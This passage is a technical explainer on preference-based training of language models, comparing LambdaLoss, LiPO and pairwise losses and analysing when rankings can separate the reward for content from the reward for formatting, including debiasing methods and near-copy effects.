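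The last row uses another set of weights from the LambdaLoss family, called NDCG-Loss2. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, give its formula. It keeps the gain difference but replaces the second factor with one that depends on $d$, the number of places between the two responses:

$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2+d)}\right|$$

This factor is 0.369 for any two adjacent responses, anywhere in the list, and falls to 0.069 for responses three places apart. The weight on the pair in which one response has better content and the other has better polish rises from 0.043 to 0.121. This version's weights no longer favour the attribute that causes the large rank gaps. When the model's order matches a ranking that puts content first, pairs that differ only in formatting have a combined weight of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for pairs that differ only in correctness.

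All these figures assume evenly spaced labels, the natural choice when we have only a ranking. Liu and colleagues argue that labels should also show how far apart the responses are. With LambdaLoss, the weight on the top and bottom responses is about 50 times smaller in a list labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 than in one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

That could help with polish. If the four answers about ice were labelled 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, to show that correctness mattered far more than formatting, the usual LambdaLoss weight on the contested middle pair would be 0.104. The weight on the top pair, which differs only in formatting, would fall to 0.049. But these labels already include a judgement of how much formatting matters. If they came from a reward model biased towards formatting, LambdaLoss would reproduce that bias.

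### What the LiPO experiments found

The LiPO labels came from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which Liu and colleagues trained on human preferences and used to compare responses in pairs. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses. Each response's label was its average chance of beating the responses in the list. They then trained the smaller model with each loss on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogue.

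The first four rows of the table show how often each model's output beat the reference text in the dataset. The last two rows show how often human raters chose each model as the best of the three. The percentages in those two rows don't add up to 100 because raters could decline to choose.

| Task and judge | Pairwise DPO | Listwise DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reward model | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
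| Summaries, PaLM 2 | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Dialogue, reward model | 91.1% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Dialogue, PaLM 2 | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Summaries, human choice | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Dialogue, human choice | 20% | 20% | 27% |

Listwise DPO, which uses the Plackett-Luce loss, did no better than DPO on all the pairs. LiPO-λ did better than both, but the size of the gain depended on how it was judged. The reward model's scores are the least independent evidence, because the models it scored were trained on its own labels. With PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge, the gain was about one point on summaries, which is within the margin of error, and about three points on dialogue. Human raters saw a large advantage on summaries, but it almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the human test with an 11-billion-parameter language model, with 27% for LiPO-λ and 25% for pairwise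 DPO.

The team also tried OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt and the labels reflected only the order. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and pairwise DPO won 25.5%, a difference of two or three of the 155 test prompts.

Liu and colleagues didn't report the length or formatting of the outputs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from polish. Length may have contributed to the dialogue results, since PaLM 2's instructions included three example judgements of dialogue and the longer reply won in all of them. One of those winning replies repeats its suggestion to make a sweet sauce for a curry within a single sentence. The example judgements for summaries, however, sometimes favoured the more concise text.

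An experiment with different weights supports the DCG formula more directly. When Liu and colleagues held either the gain difference or the discount difference constant, the results got worse. Longer lists also helped LiPO-λ more reliably than the other methods.

Two other methods from 2024 train on a smooth approximation of NDCG instead of weighting pairs. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports better results than existing pairwise and listwise methods on several tests, including AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares two responses. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024), which uses a sorting network to make the ranking step smooth, also reports better responses. Both results concern overall quality and don't show whether content or polish improved.

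### When listwise losses beat pairwise ones

ListNet's loss did much worse than pairwise DPO in the LiPO experiments, with win rates of 58.6% on summaries and 28.9% on dialogue when PaLM 2 was the judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that it suits data such as clicks, where a few items are relevant and the rest are not, whereas responses sampled from one model are all plausible.

ListNet did much better when the responses were very different. In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to rank five explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A person wrote the best explanation, and the others came from templates of declining quality, ending with nonsense about penguins and umbrellas. On the study's main benchmark, ListNet reached an NDCG of 0.924, compared with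 0.868 for RankNet (the unweighted pairwise loss) and 0.801 for predicting the quality scores directly.

According to the abstract, listwise losses do best when the quality levels are well separated, while pairwise losses work better with noisy human labels. The results fit the claim about listwise losses but give less support to the one about pairwise losses, because ListNet, a listwise method, beat RankNet, a pairwise one, on all four datasets with reported results. The paper lists LambdaRank among its methods and gives its formula but reports no scores for it, so the study doesn't test rank-weighted pairs.

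These explanations are also a poor test of whether a loss rewards content. The scoring rule added 0.05 when an explanation mentioned the label and 0.03 when it used words such as "because" or "therefore". It subtracted 0.10 from explanations in the top two levels if they were shorter than 15 words. Some models ranked the explanations perfectly, possibly by recognising the templates.

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built ranked lists of clips of simulated robots by comparing each new clip with a few already in the list. Training on all the pairs from a list usually worked better than using the listwise Plackett-Luce loss. Together with the LiPO results, this suggests that the range of quality in the list and the information in the labels matter more than whether a loss is pairwise or listwise.

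### Newer uses of LambdaLoss

Language models sometimes answer in English when the prompt is in another language. Lee and colleagues used LambdaLoss to correct this and improve the answers. They translated English preference pairs, giving each prompt four responses: a better and a worse answer, each in the prompt's language and in English. This matches the example of the four answers about ice, with language in place of formatting. The experiment shows how a loss behaves when one attribute is much easier to learn than the other, although language isn't polish, since an answer the user can't read is useless.

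The team ranked answers by quality first and language second. In a pilot study, the models learned to match the language more easily than to tell good answers from bad, and learning the language could overwhelm learning the quality. The standard formula would have set the four gains at 7, 3, 1 and 0, with a gap of 4 between the two versions of the better answer. The team instead chose 9, 7, 5 and 4, which reduced that gap to 2 and kept the gaps in quality at 3 or more.

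The change had a smaller effect than you would expect from these numbers, because the team used the distance-based weights, which are larger for pairs that are close in rank. When the model's order matches the labels, the pairs that differ only in language have a combined weight of 1.11 with the new gains, and those that differ only in quality have 0.92. With the standard gains, the weights would be 1.85 and 1.18.

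To test the gains, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and measured how often its answers beat those of a version without preference training. The new gains raised the win rate by between 1.2 and 2.4 points in Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, and lowered it by 4.3 points in Swahili. Each test had only 805 questions, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. The researchers also tried gains that put language first, ranking a worse answer in the right language above a better one in English. Compared with the new gains, these lowered the win rate by between 1.7 and 3.2 points in the same four languages and raised it by 5 points in Swahili.

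Giving all the pairs equal weight made the results noticeably worse, and the models drifted back towards English. PRO, which uses the Plackett-Luce loss, did even worse. In Chinese, it won 25% of comparisons, against 62% for LambdaLoss. Models trained with PRO generally answered in the right language, but the quality of their answers didn't improve as much. The rank weights probably explain only part of this gap, since the automatic judges in the LiPO experiments put the two kinds of loss within five points of each other.

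The best choice of LambdaLoss weights seems to vary. A hybrid called NDCG-Loss2++, which adds the distance-based weights to the usual ones, has a strong record in search, but Lee and colleagues found that either kind of weight alone could be enough. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), the hybrid scored lowest of three versions for each of two reward models, ArmoRM and DPA. *DimPO* (2026) applies LiPO's loss to a different problem, compressing the attention calculations inside a language model.

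Unlike Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues also reported a win rate corrected for the judge's tendency to reward longer answers. The correction barely changed the results for LambdaLoss in the five target languages, but it sometimes mattered in English. The Mistral-7B model trained with Chinese as the target language won 57.1% of English comparisons before the correction and 50.6% after it, so length may explain nearly all of its advantage.

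## Can rankings alone reveal how much content and polish each contributed?

Suppose a labeller scores each response by a simple rule, to which the Plackett-Luce model then adds noise:

$$r = a \times \text{content} + b \times \text{polish}$$

Each of the four answers about ice has content 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and polish 1 if it is formatted and 0 if it is plain. Earlier we chose the bonuses $a$ and $b$ ourselves, but now we want to recover them from the rankings alone. The bonuses are identifiable if enough rankings would determine them uniquely. Whether they are identifiable depends mainly on which responses appear together in the lists and whether anyone can measure the two attributes.

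### When polish rises in step with content

Suppose every correct answer in the data has formatting and every wrong one is plain. The scores of two answers to the same prompt then either differ by $a+b$ or are equal, so any two pairs of bonuses with the same sum give every ranking the same probability. The bonuses in each row below add up to 3.

| $a$ | $b$ | Correct, formatted beats wrong, plain | Correct, plain beats wrong, formatted |
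|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

The data contain only the comparison in the third column. More rankings would give more precise estimates of the 95% and of $a+b$, but no information about the last column. Longer lists don't help either. If a list contains ten answers of rising quality, each a little better formatted than the one before, every difference in score is still $a+b$ multiplied by a difference in content.

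Training still produces specific bonuses. If both start at zero and the network represents the two attributes equally strongly, each update raises both by the same amount, and they end at 1.5 each. If the network's internal signal for formatting is twice as strong as its signal for correctness, formatting ends up with four times the bonus, because the stronger signal receives larger updates and also has more effect on the score for a given weight. With bonuses of 0.6 for correctness and 2.4 for formatting, the model would fit the rankings just as well, but it would give the plain correct answer only a 14% chance of being preferred to the formatted wrong one.

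Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, give a similar example about cars. A manufacturer studies buyers' choices between two models, the more expensive of which also has better fuel economy. Two sets of weights predict exactly the same choices, but a higher price makes a car less attractive under one set and more attractive under the other. The difference is harmless while the manufacturer only predicts choices between those two cars. It would matter for a cheap, efficient car, just as the split between $a$ and $b$ matters once a language model can write formatted wrong answers.

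### When the two attributes vary separately

Now suppose we can measure both attributes and some lists break the pattern. A formatted correct answer leads a plain wrong one by $a+b$, and a plain correct answer leads a formatted wrong one by $a-b$. If labellers prefer the correct answer 95% of the time in the first comparison and 73% in the second, then $a+b$ is about 3 and $a-b$ is about 1, so $a$ is about 2 and $b$ is about 1. We can calculate this even though both attributes differ in each comparison, and the two comparisons can come from different prompts.

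Zhao, Liu and Xia prove the general rule. In each list, we pick one response and subtract its attributes from those of the others. The weights are identifiable if and only if these differences, pooled over all the lists, span every dimension. With two attributes, we can draw each difference as an arrow from the origin on a graph of content against polish, and the arrows must not all lie along one line. The same rule applies when labellers rank only their top few responses.

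The convergence proof by Zhu and colleagues contains this condition in another form. Let $d_c$ and $d_p$ be the differences in content and polish between two responses in a list, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the errors in the estimated bonuses. The proof guarantees that, as the data grows, the average over all pairs of the following quantity shrinks:

$$(e_a d_c + e_b d_p)^2$$

If $d_p$ always equals $d_c$, this quantity is zero whenever the two errors cancel, for instance when $a$ is 1 too low and $b$ is 1 too high. The same paper shows that when coverage is weak, a language model trained to choose the response with the highest estimated reward can remain clearly worse than the best possible model, however many comparisons there are. Lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data represents poorly avoids this problem.

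If we can measure the attributes, a few exceptions to the pattern are enough to estimate how much each contributed. Suppose the true bonuses are 2 and 1 and we have 1,000 comparisons. If half of them compare a plain correct answer with a formatted wrong one, and the rest compare a formatted correct answer with a plain wrong one, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.12. If only 50 of the 1,000 are of the first kind, it rises to 0.18, and with 10 it is 0.36.

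A reward model also has to learn the attributes from text, and it seems to handle correlated ones less well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference learning as the causal problem of predicting what a labeller would have chosen if a response had been different in some respect. One of their conditions for doing this is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. In one of their examples, few responses are both complete and concise.

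They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response separately for truthfulness and instruction-following, to test the effect of correlation between the two scores. They generated artificial preferences by weighting truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, then trained a reward model on those preferences without showing it the scores. They tested the model on new responses where the scores had the same correlation as in training, and on responses where the correlation was negative.

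| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would barely have detected the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the case isn't unusual. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the weights were still identifiable in principle, because no correlation was perfect. Both attributes are aspects of content, but formatting could cause a worse problem, since a network can probably detect it more easily than truthfulness.

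### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers use the same principle in conjoint analysis. They describe products by attributes such as price and size, vary the attributes across products, ask people to rank the products or choose between them, and estimate how much each attribute contributed. Stata's manual lists choice-based conjoint analysis as another name for the Plackett-Luce model.

The study in which managers ranked fictitious job applicants was of this kind. The researcher invented the applicants, so some could have good grades and no experience, and others the reverse. The ratios of the weights then describe trade-offs between attributes. In the managers' rankings for research jobs, a year of work experience was worth about 93% as much as good grades, and an internship about 60%. When price is one of the attributes, dividing the other weights by the price weight converts them into money.

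Leaving out an attribute that matters can distort the estimates. When the manual refits the research-job rankings without work experience, the weight on good grades falls from 3.14 to 1.87, and the weight on having served on the board of a club or society falls from 0.81 to −0.04. Some shrinkage is normal, because the weights are relative to the noise and the missing attribute adds to it. But that would shrink all the weights in roughly the same proportion, so it can't explain why the weight on board service fell to about zero. The example has too few rankings to be more than an illustration.

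### Why the ratio depends on disagreement

Even well-designed lists may not reveal how much content and polish each contributed. Suppose labellers see all four answers about ice and always produce the same ranking, with the correct answers first and the formatted version ahead within each pair. This ranking shows only that $b$ is greater than 0, from the order of the top two, and that $a$ is greater than $b$, from the order of the middle two. The loss is 1.16 when $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, 0.41 when $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, and very close to zero when $a = 100$ and $b = 10$. It keeps falling as the bonuses grow, so there is no best estimate, and the ranking is as consistent with a ratio of 10 to 1 as with 2 to 1.

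We can estimate the ratio of $a$ to $b$ from how often labellers break their usual order. If they rank the formatted copy above the plain one 73% of the time, $b$ is 1. If they also rank the plain correct answer above the formatted wrong one 73% of the time, $a-b$ is 1, so $a$ is 2. We learn less about the relative sizes of $a$ and $b$ when labellers are more consistent. The exact figures also depend on the model's assumption about the shape of the noise.

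A finite estimate requires that every pair of bonuses, apart from two zeros, mispredicts at least one comparison. To guarantee a finite estimate, Zhao, Liu and Xia assume only that, for each attribute, one labeller has preferred a response with more of it and another has preferred one with less, which isn't quite enough. Suppose one labeller picks a response that is two points better in content and one point worse in polish, and another picks a response that is two points better in polish and one point worse in content. These choices meet the assumption, but equal positive bonuses explain both, and the fit keeps improving as the bonuses grow, so there is no finite estimate.

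Disagreement can also come from labellers who want different things. If 73% of labellers always put content first and 27% always put polish first, their pooled choices between the plain correct answer and the formatted wrong one look exactly like those of a uniform population for whom $a-b$ is 1. Longer lists help. Zhao, Liu and Xia prove that rankings of four or more items can almost always separate two groups with different weights, as long as the attributes vary enough. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) cites a result that rankings of eight items can in principle separate up to six groups.

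It also matters who ranks which prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. If labellers write their own prompts, the rankings don't show how an expert would judge an answer to a beginner's question. In one experiment, one group judged helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The researchers varied how often each group's goal matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, all three of their reward models fell below 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. Adding mismatched cases to the training data helped all three. The same could happen with polish if programmers wrote all the coding prompts and also liked code blocks.

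### Polish that labellers value and polish that accompanies content

Polished answers can win because labellers value polish, or because the better answers happen to be the polished ones. If polish always accompanies better content, both explanations fit the rankings equally well, because a content bonus of 2 and a polish bonus of 1 give the same total as bonuses of 3 and 0. The explanations make different predictions for lists that break this pattern. For example, a formatted copy of an answer would beat a plain copy 73% of the time if the polish bonus is 1, and 50% of the time if it is 0.

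We need a complete measure of content to separate its contribution from that of polish. Suppose our measure covers correctness but not completeness, and formatted answers tend to be more complete. The estimate of $b$ will then include part of the value of completeness, even if labellers don't care about formatting.

The distinction affects what better data can achieve. If polish merely accompanies content, a reward model that gives polish a bonus is wrong, and more varied lists would correct it. But if labellers value polish itself, even a perfectly fitted reward model gives that bonus, because it accurately reflects their preferences. A developer who wants a score for content alone then has to remove the bonus, against the labellers' stated preferences.

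### Features that nobody has measured

So far we have assumed that someone supplies the measurements of content and polish. A reward model receives only text and has to find its own features, and rankings don't say which features to use. Suppose the true score is $2c + p$, where $c$ is content and $p$ is polish. A network could instead learn the features $c+p$ and $c-p$, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5:

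$$1.5\,(c+p) + 0.5\,(c-p) = 2c + p$$

Each response gets the same score under both descriptions, so rankings can't show which description is right, even if content and polish vary independently. We need more information to identify polish.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, consider two sources of extra information. One is a stand-in for the unwanted feature, such as a response's length or the presence of a certain phrase. The other is variation between labellers. In both cases they aim to recover the wanted features "up to an invertible transformation", meaning all the information in them and nothing else, though possibly in scrambled form. A reward model trained on the result would ignore polish, but we could not learn the value of $b$ from it.

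### With a known stand-in for polish

The theorem for a known stand-in has three premises. First, different underlying features must always produce different text. Second, the features must divide into those that are statistically independent of the stand-in, which the method keeps, and those that are not, which it discards. Third, the stand-in must have a wide enough influence that any event whose probability depends on the discarded features has a different probability under at least two values of the stand-in.

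The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that a summary of the text has the same distribution at every value of the stand-in. If the summary still contained information about formatting, some event defined by the summary would become more or less likely as the stand-in changed, so the distribution would change too, contradicting the assumption. The summary therefore contains only the features worth keeping. The proof doesn't use rankings, which are used afterwards, when the reward model learns to score the summaries.

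The independence premise is the hardest to satisfy. If correct answers tend to have more bullets, correctness is not independent of the bullet count, so under the theorem it counts as a feature to discard. Content may influence the unwanted features but not the stand-in itself, and anything we count in the finished text is likely to reflect that influence. The theorem therefore suits data in which labellers value polish but polish is unrelated to quality, and is much less suitable when polish accompanies good content.

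Ng and colleagues used this theorem to build a method called CARD. It compresses each text into two sets of features and penalises statistical dependence between the stand-in and the set it keeps. On artificial data with known features, the recovered features and the true ones predicted each other well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

They also ran two tests on text. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." to responses so that it usually appeared in the preferred response during training. In the other, the model had to classify shoe reviews as positive or negative, and in training the positive reviews were about colour and the negative ones about size. These patterns were weaker or reversed in the test sets. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test set where it did worst.

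| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier method that also uses the stand-in | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, but both tests seem to violate the theorem's independence assumption. If the two kinds of prompt in the phrase test were equally common, about 40% of correct answers contained the phrase, compared with only 10% of wrong ones. In the shoe reviews, the topic almost always indicated the sentiment. A method that removed everything related to the stand-in would therefore have removed much of the useful information too, which may be why CARD's worst results were not far above chance. The theorem doesn't explain why CARD kept as much of that information as it did.

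### Without a stand-in

The theorem for an unknown stand-in relies on comparing labellers. If one labeller responds to correctness, completeness and headings, and another to correctness, completeness and emojis, they share only correctness and completeness. The theorem gives conditions under which the shared features are recoverable, and a corollary adds two conditions under which the shared features are exactly the wanted ones. The table lists the conditions for a model with $n$ features.

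| Condition | What it means for content and polish |
|---|---|
| Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the features, plus independent noise | If headings help only thorough answers, that combination must count as a feature |
| The distribution of rewards determines its parameters | A technical condition that ordinary bell-curve noise satisfies |
| The features take values in $n$ independent directions | Polish can't always rise in step with content |
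| The labellers' weights vary in $n$ independent directions | There must be at least as many labellers as features |
| Among labellers who respond to the same features, the weights follow no fixed linear relation | Labellers can't all trade headings against accuracy at the same rate |
| Every labeller responds to every wanted feature | If one labeller ignores completeness, completeness drops out |
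| No unwanted feature matters to every labeller | If all labellers respond to headings, headings stay in |

The last two conditions come from the corollary. Ng and colleagues say that if every labeller takes a spurious feature into account, nothing distinguishes it from a genuine one. The guarantee would therefore fail if all labellers liked tidy formatting, even if some liked it more than others, because the theorem depends only on whether a labeller's weight on a feature is zero. At least one labeller must be indifferent to headings, for example, since a labeller who dislikes them is still influenced by them.

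Whether such labellers exist probably depends on the kind of polish. Some people may not care about emojis or bold text, and the theorem could then be used to remove those. A layout that makes an answer easier to read may appeal to nearly everyone, and it would then count as content under the theorem. Shared taste may be a greater risk when language models do the ranking, since most of the models in *Judging the Judges* favoured markdown much more than the human annotators did.

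The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it concerns the reward values that each labeller assigns, whereas rankings reveal only differences between scores. It also requires a record of who ranked what, which a pooled dataset may not include. Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the case with a known stand-in, so this second theorem remains untested.

### Separating the features inside the reward model

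*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that needs neither a stand-in nor labellers' identities. It splits the language model's internal summary of a response into supposedly causal and non-causal features, and computes the reward from the causal ones alone. A second predictor learns to predict the labeller's preference from the non-causal features, while training alters those features to make it fail. Another component learns to rebuild the original summary from both sets, which discourages the model from discarding information, and two penalties limit how much information each set can hold.

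Their theorem resembles Ng and colleagues' theorem for a known stand-in, but replaces the stand-in with several environments, such as datasets from different sources. It assumes that the environments differ only in their non-causal features, and that labellers respond only to the causal features and in the same way everywhere. The learned features must have the same distribution in every environment, which rules out any trace of formatting if formatting varies enough between environments. This is nearly the same as the earlier argument, but the next step is new and uses the reward. The true causal features must contain no more information than is needed to predict the reward, and the learned features must also be sufficient to predict it. The learned features therefore can't merge two different values of the true ones, because that would give a smaller summary that predicted the reward equally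 well.

These premises exclude polish that labellers value. If headings affect labellers' choices, they are causal by definition, and the reward model should keep rewarding them. The premise about environments is also hard to meet if the sources differ in quality. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the models that users preferred also used more formatting, so if each model were treated as an environment, content and polish would vary together.

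The theorem also doesn't describe how CausalRM learns. CausalRM trains without environment labels, and none of its loss terms requires the learned features to have the same distribution across environments. The second predictor might even cause the causal features to encode formatting. Formatting that accompanies winning answers helps to predict preferences, so training tends to remove it from the non-causal features. The causal features may then have to carry it so that the summary can still be rebuilt.

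CausalRM did outperform a standard reward model on preference pairs from datasets it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 85.6% in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the standard model. Its average reward for correct mathematical solutions barely changed with their length. When Yang and colleagues changed only a solution's final answer, from correct to wrong, CausalRM lowered the solution's score 86% of the time and the standard model did so 65% of the time. These results are good evidence that CausalRM's scores depend more on content, at least in mathematics, but none of the tests varied headings, bullets or bold text.

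Their test with a planted phrase comes closest to testing polish. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning responses and 20% of the losing ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, its odds of being the winner are therefore 16 times what they would be from content alone. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this is a bonus of $\log 16$, or 2.77 points. Labellers who valued the phrase at 2.77 points could have produced exactly the same data. A reward model that fitted the rankings perfectly would add that bonus, and the rankings contain no evidence that it shouldn't.

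The researchers then added the phrase to 30% of all test responses, winners and losers alike. On test data of the same kind as the training data, this lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. Since the rankings support the bonus, CausalRM's resistance must come from the restrictions on what it can learn. Most of it seems to come from compression. The standard model scored 59.2%, a version with a single compressed set of features scored 66.8%, and the full method scored 70.6%. Without the two penalties that limit information, the full method fell to 46.0%, below the standard model. It isn't obvious why compression would discard the phrase before the content, because a fixed phrase takes very little information to represent.

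## What goes wrong when real rankings break the model's assumptions?

So far we have assumed, following the Plackett-Luce model, that labellers form a separate impression of each response, apply the same standards at every rank, and make errors of the same typical size whatever they are judging. Real labellers may do none of these things, in which case the fitted contributions of content and polish can be wrong even if the lists are varied enough to identify them.

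### Restyled copies split the vote

Suppose labellers prefer a correct answer, A, to a wrong answer, B, half the time, so the two should have equal scores. Now add B2, a restyled copy of B. The labellers care only about what an answer claims, so they always rank B and B2 next to each other, in random order. A therefore comes first in half the rankings and last in the other half.

B and B2 get the same fitted score, by symmetry. Let $x = e^{r_A - r_B}$. If we train on first choices only, the model has to give A a 50% chance of beating two equal rivals:

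$$\frac{x}{x+2} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad x = 2, \qquad r_A - r_B = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

With full rankings, the average log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{x}{x+2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{1}{x+2}\cdot\frac{1}{x+1}\right)$$

The maximum satisfies $2x^2 + x - 2 = 0$, so $x$ is about 0.78 and the gap is about −0.25. If we split the rankings into pairs, A wins half its comparisons with each copy, so the gap is correctly 0. A second copy makes both errors larger.

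| Trained on | B alone | B and one copy | B and two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 0 | +0.69 | +1.10 |
| Full rankings | 0 | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| All pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the model to first choices alone overrates A because the two copies split the votes for the wrong answer. Each copy comes first only a quarter of the time, so A's estimated attractiveness is twice that of either copy. Fitting it to full rankings underrates A. When A loses, it loses one stage to B and the next to B2, and the second loss counts as new evidence against A, even though anyone who prefers B to A also prefers B2 to A. When A wins, the remaining stage only compares B with B2, so it adds nothing in A's favor.

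Both errors come from assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with people guessing someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely choices, adding "feline" should leave "dog" at 50%, but a model that scores all three words equally lowers it to 33%. They argue that preferences between texts can't satisfy the assumption, because every message has others that are virtually equivalent.

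They also describe an experiment with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. In both setups they tested, a large majority of labellers preferred GPT-4's answers. When labellers chose between one answer of each kind, the reward model learned to score GPT-4's answers higher. When each list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. If the three similar answers split their votes evenly, this reversal happens whenever the majority is below 75%.

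The number of copies can therefore distort the apparent value of both content and polish. Training on first choices favours whichever kind of answer is rarer in the list, while training on full rankings favours the more common kind. If a language model formats most of its samples, a plain answer could score higher or lower just because it is rare, regardless of what labellers think of formatting.

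Giving every answer the same number of copies fixes only part of this. Suppose a list contains the correct answer and a wrong one, each in a plain and a formatted version, and 73% of labellers rank the two correct versions on top. If labellers don't care about formatting, fitting the model to first choices or to pairs gives the right gap for correctness, 1.00. Fitting it to full rankings gives 1.21, because the second correct version's position is counted as independent evidence.

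### Why pairs are safer but not immune

Pairwise training gave the right answer above because the labellers were indifferent to style. Suppose instead that they use formatting only to break ties. They still put both correct versions on top 73% of the time, and they put the formatted version first within each pair of copies 73% of the time. All six pairs then split 73 to 27.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this. If the formatted correct answer beats the plain correct one, and the plain correct one beats the formatted wrong one, the model must predict that the first beats the last by a bigger majority than in either of those comparisons. The best fit gives correctness 1.03 points and formatting 0.53, so it predicts that the plain correct answer beats the formatted wrong one 62% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. With enough formatting, a wrong answer could outscore a correct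 one under this reward model, even though the labellers never let formatting outweigh correctness.

Pairwise training can also violate a related condition from voting theory, which says that adding a third option shouldn't change which of two options wins. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained on pairwise preferences almost always produced the majority's favourite when there were two options. Adding a third option made it almost always produce the other of the original two.

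When labellers have different tastes, the model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are included. Suppose 55% of labellers rank a formatted wrong answer first, a plain correct one second and a plain wrong one last. The other 45% prioritise correctness and dislike formatting, so they rank the plain correct answer first, the plain wrong one second and the formatted wrong one last. If we fit the model only to comparisons between the formatted wrong answer and the plain correct one, the wrong answer scores 0.20 higher. If we include all three pairs, the correct answer scores 0.53 higher. Adding the third response favoured correctness here, but adding a different one could favour formatting.

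This happens because a pairwise fit to a complete set of comparisons orders responses by their average win rate, much like a Borda count, the voting rule that awards points for each rival a candidate beats. The correct answer beats the plain wrong one in every ranking, which raises its average. *Jackpot!* proposes a maximal lottery instead, which picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average in majority votes. In the same simulation, the third option barely changed the lottery's result.

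Near-copies can also lead a pairwise reward model to misrank two responses whose order is undisputed. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with one voter and three responses, each described by two coordinates. If we read the coordinates as polish and content, the voter cares mostly about content and a little about polish:

| Response | Polish | Content |
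|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | slightly below 0 | slightly above 0 |

The voter prefers c to b because c has better content. But if the overall size of the reward model's weights is limited, nearly all the weight goes to polish. The large difference in polish separates a from both b and c, while misranking b and c adds very little to the loss because they are so similar. The fitted reward therefore puts b above c. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget that goes mainly to differences that are large or common in the data.

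With several voters, the weights need no explicit limit, because disagreement between voters also keeps them from growing. Polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights can still misrank pairs on which all the voters agree. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards avoid this if the comparisons are equally large and spread evenly in every direction. For content and polish, that condition would mean neither attribute varies more than the other in the training data.

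### Giving copies less weight

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) look for a training method whose rewards hardly change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing response. They prove that standard pairwise training with a small penalty on large scores doesn't have this property. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how the model can treat the number of variants as meaningful, although comparisons among them provide little new information.

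Their remedy is to give each response a weight, $w$, equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{y_1, y_2} w(y_1)\,w(y_2)\,p(y_1 \succ y_2)\log\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of labellers who prefer the first response and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. In one example, three responses are at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives that response and its copy a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to near-copies if labellers value similar responses similarly.

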